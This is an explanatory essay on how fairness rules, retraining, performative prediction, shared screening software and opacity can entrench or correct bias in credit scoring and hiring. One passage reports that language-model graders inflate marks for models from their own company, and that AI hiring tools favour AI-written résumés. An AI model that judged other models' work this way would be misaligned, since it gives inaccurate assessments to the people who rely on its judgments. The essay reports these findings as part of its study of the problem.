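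If a default costs a bank four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when ρ > 4(1 − ρ), or ρ > 80%, which is stricter than the borrower's break-even of two-thirds. A bank that maximises profit therefore turns away everyone between 67% and 80%, whom a loan would help on average. But it will not lower any group's average score, and this holds whenever a default, relative to a repayment, hurts the bank's profit more than the borrower's score.

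### When equal approval rates backfire

Demographic parity, a natural response to unequal lending, requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Liu and colleagues prove that this rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In an invented population that illustrates how the rule can do harm, group A makes up 18% of applicants and group B 82%, the same shares the team used for Black and white Americans.

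| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Average score change per loan | Bank's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 80% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | None | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | −60 | −2.0 |

Profit is measured in multiples of what one repaid loan earns. Without any rule, the bank lends only to people in the top row and approves 30% of group A and 80% of group B. The average score in group A, including the people the bank refused, rises by 0.3 × 52.5 = 15.75 points.

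Under demographic parity, the bank must approve either more of group A or fewer of group B. Cutting both groups' approval rates by one percentage point loses 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 in profit on B and saves at most 0.18 × 2.0 = 0.36 on A, even when the loans to A are the worst in the table. So the bank keeps lending to 80% of B and raises A to 80% as well, which means lending to many people with only a 40% chance of repaying. Group A's average score changes by 15.75 + 1.5 − 18 = −0.75 points, a fall caused by a rule meant to protect the group.

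The result depends on group A being small. If A made up more than 20% of applicants, bad loans to A would cost the bank more than good loans to B earned. The bank would then approve 50% of both groups, and A's average score would rise by 17.25 points, a better result than with no rule. Equality of opportunity also gives the better result, even if A makes up 18% of applicants. The bank would approve 50% of A and about 60% of B, giving repayers in either group a 67% chance of getting a loan.

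Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt as a defaulter. For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black applicants' average score, while equality of opportunity did not. When the ratio was ten to one, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule did harm. But the team also proves that in some populations, equality of opportunity makes the bank approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

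These results cover one round of lending, and the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points themselves. Their model also assumes that the bank correctly estimates everyone's chances of repaying. If the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's chances, it lends that group too little to begin with, and fairness rules become more likely to help. Selective labels preserve this kind of error, so a regulator who worried only about over-lending could easily overlook under-lending.

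### Groups that settle at different levels

Over many rounds, the share of a group that can repay may itself change. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow this share, α, from one round to the next:

α(t + 1) = g₀(1 − α(t)) + g₁α(t)

Here *g*₀ is the probability that someone who could not repay becomes able to, and *g*₁ is the probability that someone who could repay stays that way. Both depend on how many people get loans. If they stayed constant, α would settle at *g*₀ / (1 − *g*₁ + *g*₀). With *g*₀ = 0.3 and *g*₁ = 0.9, 75% of the group ends up creditworthy. If a second group gets fewer loans and its figures are 0.2 and 0.85, it settles at 57%. Each group's loop is a correcting one, but the two loops lead to these different levels even if both groups start at 65%.

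Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of a fairness rule depends on how approval affects people. Approval may give them a "leg-up", for example by paying for training that leads to a better job. Or they may relax once they have the loan, a "lack of motivation" effect. Suppose features such as credit scores describe two groups equally well, but the groups respond differently to decisions. If the leg-up effect dominates, demographic parity and equality of opportunity both narrow the long-run gap between the groups, or at least do not widen it. If lack of motivation dominates, both rules widen the gap, or at least do not narrow it. Sometimes imposing a rule makes two groups unequal when they would have ended up equal without it.

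Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on credit-score data under the leg-up assumption, and demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equality of opportunity. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their one-round simulation. In Liu's model, people who cannot afford the loan default and their scores drop by 150 points, whereas Zhang's team assumes that being approved makes them more likely to be creditworthy next time. Zhang's assumption seems optimistic for an ordinary consumer loan, although the team cites studies of group lending in which training for borrowers improved repayment.

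Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, suggest another reason why groups might settle at different levels. Becoming qualified costs something, and people pay that cost only if the decision-maker is likely to notice. Let *w* be the value of being approved and *C* the cost. A person invests if

w(TPR − FPR) > C

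where TPR is the approval rate for qualified members of their group and FPR the rate for unqualified members. Say approval is worth $1,000 and costs are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. If a lender approves 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in one group, 80% of that group will invest. If its model is worse at telling people apart in another group, with rates of 60% and 20%, only 40% will. When the lender retrains, it sees a group with few creditworthy members and may become stricter, which weakens the incentive further.

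A Microsoft Research article on the paper illustrates the loop with university admissions. Qualified students in one group score above 1200 on the SAT, an American entrance test, while those in the other group score above 1500. The university sets its cut-off at 1400. Many qualified students in the first group miss out, so fewer students in that group prepare. The next year there are fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500, and the university raises the cut-off to 1500.

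If a single rule could perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people in every group, and costs were distributed the same way in each, all groups would reach the same level of qualification. When no single rule suits every group, there tend to be several stable outcomes, each favouring a different group, and the starting point can determine which one occurs. However, the model assumes that applicants know how often people like them get approved and plan accordingly. Someone who doesn't know how lenders score her group cannot respond in this way, so opacity may slow this particular loop.

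### Retraining on outcomes the model caused

So far the loan has changed what happens at the next application. A prediction can also affect repayment of the very loan it concerns, through the interest rate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. Ordinary machine learning looks for model settings θ that give the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model in use, so the team writes D(θ) for the population that results from deploying model θ. The performative risk is the model's average error ℓ on the population it creates:

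PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining would not change it, because it already fits the population it has created better than any other model would:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if people do not react too strongly to the model, that is, if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the population can shift when the model changes a little, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the multiplier *k*.

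Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, an example that adapts easily to lending. Suppose two types of borrower have default rates of 70% and 30% when no model influences them. (These rates are far too high for a real bank, but they keep the sums simple.) Each prediction moves the true rate from this starting point further away from 50%, by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. A model fitted to the original data predicts 70% and 30%. After the lender acts on it, the rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining on those outcomes gives rates of 74.8% and 25.2%, and the process converges on 75% and 25%.

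The stable model's predictions are exactly right, and the gap in risk between the two types of borrower has grown from 40 points to 50. The model caused the extra 10 points, but anyone who looked only at the final data would conclude that the whole gap existed before the model was used.

In this example, the performatively optimal model predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, while the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because it pushes borrowers towards the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict. A lender that fully accounted for its own influence and cared only about accuracy would therefore treat the riskier borrowers even worse.

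If the theorem's conditions don't hold, retraining may never settle. In one of the team's counterexamples, a high prediction makes the outcome low and a low prediction makes it high, so the model alternates between the two forever, much like Merton's "suicidal" prophecy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one assumption fails. Convergence can also lead to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the population reacts weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where retraining would lead to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of all.

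The theory covers any kind of reaction, but the 2020 paper's credit simulation tests gaming rather than the interest-rate effect. Applicants change details in their files to look safer, which doesn't affect whether they default. The simulation is therefore evidence about how retraining works when applicants game the model, but it provides little evidence about how often predictions fulfil themselves.

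### A wrong score that tests as accurate

Suppose two groups of 1,000 borrowers each have a true default risk of 10%, but a lender's model scores the first group at 10% and the second at 15%. For simplicity, assume that borrowers who default repay nothing. To break even at those scores on one-year loans of $10,000, the lender has to charge the first group 11.1% interest and the second 17.6%, or about $650 more per borrower. Some borrowers in the second group can't afford the extra interest, so 150 of the group default instead of 100.

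An auditor who compares predicted and observed default rates will find that both are 10% in one group and 15% in the other. Because the rates match, the model is calibrated, and the second group's higher interest rate seems to reflect a higher risk. Retraining does not change the model, so it is also performatively stable. Yet 50 people in the second group have defaulted who would have repaid at the lower interest rate.

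The model also becomes better at ranking borrowers once the lender uses it. Ranking is measured by the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. Before the lender used the model, this probability was 50%, the same as chance, because the groups did not differ. Afterwards it is about 56%, and the entire increase comes from the harm done to borrowers by using the model.

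Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove the general point for medicine. A model can keep ranking patients well after a hospital starts using it, even though decisions based on it make some of those patients worse off. They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed outcomes, which defeats the purpose of using it for decisions. This suggests testing a model's calibration on data from before its deployment. The lender's model would have failed that test, because it predicted a 15% default rate for people who were defaulting at 10%. But a lender that has used similar models for years may have no such data.

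The example also assumes that the higher price happens to raise defaults by exactly the size of the model's error. If the price effect were only 60% as large as the error (*k* = 0.6), defaults would rise to 13%, the retrained model would predict 13%, and defaults would fall to 11.8% in the next round. The error would shrink to 60% of its size each round and eventually vanish. A self-fulfilling error lasts only if borrowers are very sensitive to price or the lender seldom retrains. Otherwise it is temporary, though several years of overcharging still seriously harms the borrowers who paid.

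In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions should judge a predictive system by what its use does to people, not just by its accuracy. For a lender, this would mean asking how many more borrowers default because they are charged a higher price. Ordinary loan records don't show this, because they record each borrower at only one price.

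### Evidence from real lending

The best-documented inequality in credit scoring is in how precisely scores predict default. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used American credit scores are less precise for historically underserved groups. The main reason was that these groups' credit files contained less useful information, not that the scoring models used it badly. A thin file, for example, contains few accounts or only a short history. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals.

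Imprecise predictions can hurt a group even when the errors go in both directions. For example, suppose half of a group has a 90% chance of repaying, the other half has a 60% chance, and the lender's cut-off is 80%. With good files, the lender approves the more reliable half. With empty files, it can't distinguish between borrowers, so it assigns everyone the group average of 75% and refuses them all. (If the group's average were above the cut-off, everyone would be approved instead.) The average prediction is correct with either kind of file, so a check for average error would find no bias.

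It seems very plausible that a thin credit file can perpetuate itself. If a lender refuses the applicant, no new account appears on the file, and the next lender has just as little information. But Blattner and Nelson measured the difference in precision, not this cycle.

Better algorithms do not necessarily make lending more equal. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. When the team fed the predictions into a model of the mortgage market, differences in interest rates grew both between and within groups.

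Liu, Wilson and colleagues mistakenly cite an earlier version of this study as an example of a harmful feedback loop observed in credit markets. *Delayed Impact*, which has the same lead author, correctly describes the study as a static model without feedback. The other credit study they cite, by Aneja and Avenancio-León (2019), comes closer. It links imprisonment to reduced access to credit, and reduced access to reoffending. That cycle is real, but it involves the courts rather than a lender retraining its model.

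The separate links in the lending loop therefore have much better support than the loop as a whole. Lenders certainly lack outcomes for most people they refuse, and there is good evidence that scores are less precise for disadvantaged groups. Evidence on how these effects combine over several rounds comes mostly from simulations that draw heavily on a single source. The 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues and new work from 2026 all start from the same Federal Reserve collection of American credit scores, a snapshot from 2003. The researchers simulated the later rounds. Observing the full loop would require several generations of one lender's models and the later repayment history of the people each model refused.

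### When lending builds a record

Feedback can also work in a disadvantaged group's favour. The bank described earlier, which loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, might consider an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying, just below the cut-off. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit, lending to her loses the bank 0.05 on average. But if she repays, her record improves. If her chance of repaying the next loan is then 85%, that loan earns 0.25 on average. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The expected gain from the second loan is therefore 0.79 × 0.25 = 0.20, so the bank gains about 0.15 over both rounds, compared with nothing if it refuses her both times.

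*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. It models a bank that chooses how much weight to give fairness relative to its own losses, and compares the options after borrowers' scores have responded to the bank's decisions. Suppose that approving disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state where the bank loses less than if it had refused them. Then a small or zero weight on fairness is never the best choice, because some larger weight does at least as well on both the bank's losses and fairness, and strictly better on one of them.

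The theorem is simplest for rules that reduce the burden on the worst-off group, since these never lower anyone's approval rate. A rule that equalises the two groups might also cut approvals in the advantaged group. The theorem then requires that the bank's gain from one group outweigh its loss on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one. On the credit-score data, small weights on fairness were inferior in each of the three settings the team compared. A gain for the lender does not prove that borrowers are better off. If the bank measures its losses by how accurately it classifies people, its results can improve because defaulters' scores have collapsed, making them easy to recognise.

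The range of repayment chances in which both the bank and the borrower benefit may be narrow. If repaying a first loan always raises the chance of repaying the next by six percentage points, as in the example, the bank breaks even over two loans when the initial chance of repayment is about 77%. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, borrowers benefit on average as long as that chance is above 67%. Between 67% and 77%, a loan still tends to help the borrower, but somebody else would have to cover the bank's loss.

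In a credit-builder loan, the lender keeps the money in a locked account until the borrower has finished paying, so the borrower mainly gets a repayment history. In an experiment reported in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) randomly encouraged some people to take one. Credit scores did not change on average, because large gains for some people offset large losses for others. Whether a person gained or lost depended on how much they were already borrowing in instalments, and the losses came from people who fell behind on existing loans. This fits the delayed-impact model quite well. A small loan can start a useful record for someone who can afford it, but damage the record of someone whose budget is already stretched.

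## Hiring software, human reviewers and shared errors

In 2014, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software that would score job applicants from one to five stars. As Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the team built 500 models for different jobs and locations. It trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

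By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool's scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Résumés lost points for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges also scored lower. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score. Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but could not rule out that the models would pick up other stand-ins for gender. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team. The tool had also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random.

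This is a clear case of inherited bias, but not of an amplification loop. For the bias to grow, Amazon would have had to use the scores to choose people and then retrain the models on the results. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If anything, the episode illustrates a correcting loop, because the people who found the bias worked for the company that owned the software and could shut it down.

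### How rejection changes who applies next

A loop can form without any retraining if rejected people stop applying. Suppose two groups of 1,000 equally capable people apply for the same seasonal work every year. A screening tool passes 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, and each year 30% of those who fail never apply again. After five years, 444 people in the first group still apply and 371 in the second, so the tool passes 222 and 148. The second group began with 80% as many passes as the first and now has 67%, although the tool has not changed. This is a sampling loop, like the one in which a speech-recognition product drove away non-native speakers.

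The 30% is invented, and there is little evidence on what the real figure might be. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, say that repeated rejection may discourage people from looking for work and cause some to leave the labour force, but they did not measure this. There is better evidence that long unemployment lowers a person's chances of getting interviews, and they cite earlier research on this, including a 2013 field experiment by Kory Kroft and colleagues. So if software wrongly rejects someone for a year, the next employer sees a real gap on her résumé and may reject her because of it. The original error has then helped to create evidence that seems to justify it. But that research concerns unemployment in general, and nobody seems to have tracked people rejected by a particular screening tool to find out how often this happens.

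### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Many employers have a person review the software's recommendations, which should correct its errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They then tested whether reviewers correct a biased system's recommendations.

The experiment had 528 participants, recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable hiring tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with equally good work histories. The fifth was unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Names and club memberships signalled race, and all the candidates were men. Participants who chose only qualified candidates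 had to favour one group, picking two people from it and one from the other.

For high-status jobs, participants had a 49% chance of choosing more White than non-White candidates, whether they saw no AI recommendations or balanced ones. The chance rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. The team also tested a milder bias, based on how strongly three real language models favoured White candidates. With that bias, the chance was 75%, close to the rate in the recommendations.

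Distrusting the system did not fully protect people. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to help a little, raising selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by about 13%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in their training. This result is weak support for that proposal, because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

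The experiment probably exaggerates how readily real recruiters follow AI recommendations. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without rejecting a clearly better applicant. A recruiter who would have to reject one may well resist. Still, near ties must be common when hundreds of people apply for one job, and an AI that consistently breaks them the same way could decide who gets many of the interviews.

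### People who absorb the bias

Wilson and colleagues measured what people chose with the recommendations in front of them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether the bias changes people's own judgement.

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It labelled 65% of new sets as "more sad", turning a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15.

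The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When nothing indicates which answer is right, always guessing the more common one produces the fewest errors. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial labels. A network trained on labels that were accurate except for 3% they had switched to "sad" had a bias of exactly 3 points. A network trained on random labels, 53% of them "sad", classified every set as sad. This could matter for hiring, since managers' ratings of employees are presumably noisy too.

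Fifty new people then did the task alongside the biased network. They answered each set before seeing the network's answer to it, so they were not copying. Their rate of "sad" answers was 49.9% beforehand, averaged 56.3% during the interaction and reached 61.4% in the last block. A comparison group that saw other people's answers did not become significantly more biased. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed a person had given them also became more biased, though less so.

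A bias of 3 points among the first group became an average of about 6 points among the last, so the multiplier *k* for one trip round this loop was roughly 2. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so it is not known whether the next round would have doubled the bias again. People working alone tended to correct themselves. The first group's bias fell from almost 7 points in the opening block to less than 2 after that.

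In another of the experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the answer by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People said the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the influence was equal, and people have little reason to resist influence they do not notice.

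The experiment closest to hiring used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. They asked 100 people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, both before and after showing them some of these images. People chose a White man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. How long the effect lasts is unknown. If it lasted even a few days, a recruiter could carry one system's bias into decisions made without it.

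### One screener, many employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified woman applies to all ten. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same software on the same information, they make the same mistakes, and the chance rises to 20%.

On average, people get two wrongful rejections in both situations. An auditor who checked the employers separately would find a 20% error rate at each and could not tell the two situations apart.

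Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop. Bommasani and colleagues studied it using records from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients ask applicants to play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data covered almost 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. The vendor recommended 58% of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejections, because a person was unlikely to look at them.

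Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 42% would reject about 3%, although this comparison is rough because rates differed between positions. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten. The team's own baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected from every position they applied to was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

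One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant in later applications during that time. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company. An applicant to two employers that use the same model gets only one evaluation, even if she thinks they are assessing her separately.

It is less clear how many of these rejections were mistakes. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and an applicant unsuited to a type of work might be rejected everywhere even if every employer judged separately. They compared their data with an earlier study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. There, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's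 team designed the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. That difference, rather than the shared vendor, could explain some of the contrast between the two datasets.

The pymetrics data also contained racial disparities that the overall averages hid. American regulators look for disparate impact by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The official guidance for New York City's audit law appears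 to allow vendors to pool data across positions, which can hide such disparities.

### Does a shared screener leave more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual worry about monoculture, as in the ten-employer example, mistakenly treats a rejection as final. Employers have jobs to fill, so if one hires the top-ranked candidate, the next, using the same ranking, hires the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm.

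In an example with three candidates, two employers each hire a different person. If both employers use the same random ranking, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings. If each employer has its own random ranking, she is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The probability is one-third in both cases.

This is a good objection to counting rejections as though they were lost jobs. In the earlier example, other people would fill the places that the 200,000 qualified applicants did not get. But a shared algorithm can affect who misses out over time. Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates, and the first ranks them A, B, C while the second ranks them A, C, B. B is left out if the first employer picks before the second, and C is left out if the second picks before the first. Over several rounds of hiring, B and C may take turns being unemployed.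 If both employers use the ranking A, B, C, then C is left out every time. Total unemployment is the same, but C bears all of it, and long unemployment makes later interviews less likely.

Hedden and Raghavan are more sympathetic to a different criticism, that a single algorithm wastes information. Several different algorithms can catch each other's mistakes and are more likely to give an unfamiliar kind of candidate a chance. A single system could get some of these benefits by combining many algorithms, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

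### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from different vendors may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports on an analysis of more than 130 models, which also found that errors grew more alike as models became more capable.

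Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%. When each firm picked one of the models at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were no doubt poor candidates, so the 20% is not a count of errors.

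The most detailed recent measurements come from *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026). The researchers gave ten language models pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which one to call back. For one applicant in each pair, they varied the name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal age. They tested every model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

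Post-training made the models better at choosing people whose skills and experience matched the job, but it also made their decisions much more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. After post-training, models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that occurred in eight of the ten models.

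Much of the agreement probably reflects better judgement about qualifications, but the age bias does not. Bone and colleagues point out that human discrimination varies a lot between employers, as Kline's study found for race, so a person treated unfairly by one employer may do better at another. A bias that most models share reduces that protection. The team tested only open models small enough to run on a single processor, so the figures may not apply to the larger commercial systems that many employers use. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate models would agree more.

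### Models that read and learn from other models

Applicants also use language models, which creates another route for feedback. A study listed in FeedBagel's *Study Finds Racial Disparities and Homogeneous Rejection Patterns in Algorithmic Hiring Systems* found that AI hiring tools favour résumés written by AI over those written by people. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used language models to grade other models' answers. The graders inflated the marks of less accurate models, especially those from the grader's own company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

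If such a preference is common in real screening tools, an applicant can raise her score by having a model rewrite her résumé, without becoming better at the job. Other applicants then have to do the same to keep up. An employer that later retrains its software on successful applicants' résumés would train it largely on text written by language models, and résumés that people wrote themselves would look more and more unusual. This is speculation, since nobody has observed the full cycle.

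In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023), Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues compare this kind of retraining to compound interest, with a growth factor β that plays the same role as *k*. They say β is typically above 1 and give the example of hiring software trained on past hiring decisions, but they did not measure β. In 2024, Sierra Wyllie and colleagues ran experiments on models trained on other models' output and found that fairness and the representation of minorities could decline over successive generations of models, even when the original data was unbiased.

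A constant β is too simple, though. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, training a network multiplied the bias by about 1 when the labels were accurate, by about 5 when they were ordinary human judgements and by about 17 when they were random. In the last case the network was already classifying everything as sad, so the bias could not grow. An employer with reliable measures of job performance therefore faces much less risk from retraining than one that relies on managers' impressions.

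Bias can also arise from a model's own decisions, even without biased historical data. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* describes a simulation in which language models hired people from four fictional ethnic groups. All four groups had the same chance of succeeding, but the models came to segregate them, scoring about 65% higher on a measure of segregation than people had in the original psychology experiment. A likely explanation is selective labels, meaning that a model sees results only for the people it hires. If the first person hired from one group happens to do well, the model may keep choosing that group for that job and never get evidence that the others are just as good. Exploration, which here means trying people from the other groups in that job, would correct the mistake.

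### Where software has helped

Human recruiters are biased as well, so replacing some of their judgement can make hiring fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) summarises a field study by Pisanelli (2022) in which a simple language model screened résumés. The gender gap in interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller than when human recruiters screened them. Newer or larger models will not necessarily do as well. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, two of the researchers behind the résumé experiment, in which AI models preferred résumés with White-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests.

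Bommasani and colleagues cite other studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better applicants, or to ones with less traditional backgrounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. These findings are compatible because the result depends on whether the employer's system is accurate or biased. In the dot experiment, an accurate system improved people's judgement and a biased one distorted it.

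The researchers had 495 of pymetrics' models score a random sample of 939 applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so the software had not shut anyone out of every job. But people in the data had submitted an average of only 1.24 applications. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely than they really had, but still to plausible jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

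Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared system also has a practical advantage, since discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm is responsible for it. If the ten employers in the earlier example share a tool and the vendor halves its error rate, the number of qualified people whom all ten reject falls from 200,000 to 100,000 at once. But someone has to find the errors first. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics because the company gave them its data, and they know of no workable way to get such data from other vendors.

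## How opacity keeps bias from being found

When outsiders cannot get records like those from pymetrics, a bias can go unnoticed for years. In a reinforcing loop, the bias keeps growing meanwhile, so opacity can make it worse by delaying its discovery, even if the multiplier *k* stays the same.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret, most people lack the technical skill to read its workings, and some models are too complex for even their builders to understand. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives much the same reasons why people struggle to tell whether an algorithm has discriminated against them.

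Secrecy affects everyone outside the vendor, often including the deployer, but a contract or a court order can end it. Lack of technical skill mainly affects the person judged, the general public and many deployers. Publishing the source code would not help a loan applicant who can't read it, though it might help an auditor acting for her. Complexity affects everyone, including the vendor's engineers, who can have every number inside a neural network and still not know why it refused a particular applicant.

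Cathy O'Neil thinks complexity matters least. In a 2026 SuperDataScience Podcast interview, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*, she points out that some scores for the risk of reoffending are just questionnaires with the points added up. Almost anyone could follow such a score if the vendor published the points.

All three sources concern how a system decides. To find a bias between groups, people also need to know how the system has treated everyone else. An applicant who understood every line of a lender's code would still not know who else had applied or who got a loan.

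### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from one group and 40% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. The number of decisions needed from each group to detect this gap with a standard statistical test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap of five points instead of ten would take about 1,560 decisions per group.

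An applicant sees only one decision. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the lender had this bias against her group, a refusal should raise her estimate only to 55%. Even if 100 people from each group compared their decisions, they would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap. In reality, the groups would also differ in income and debts, and the lender holds the information needed to adjust for those differences.

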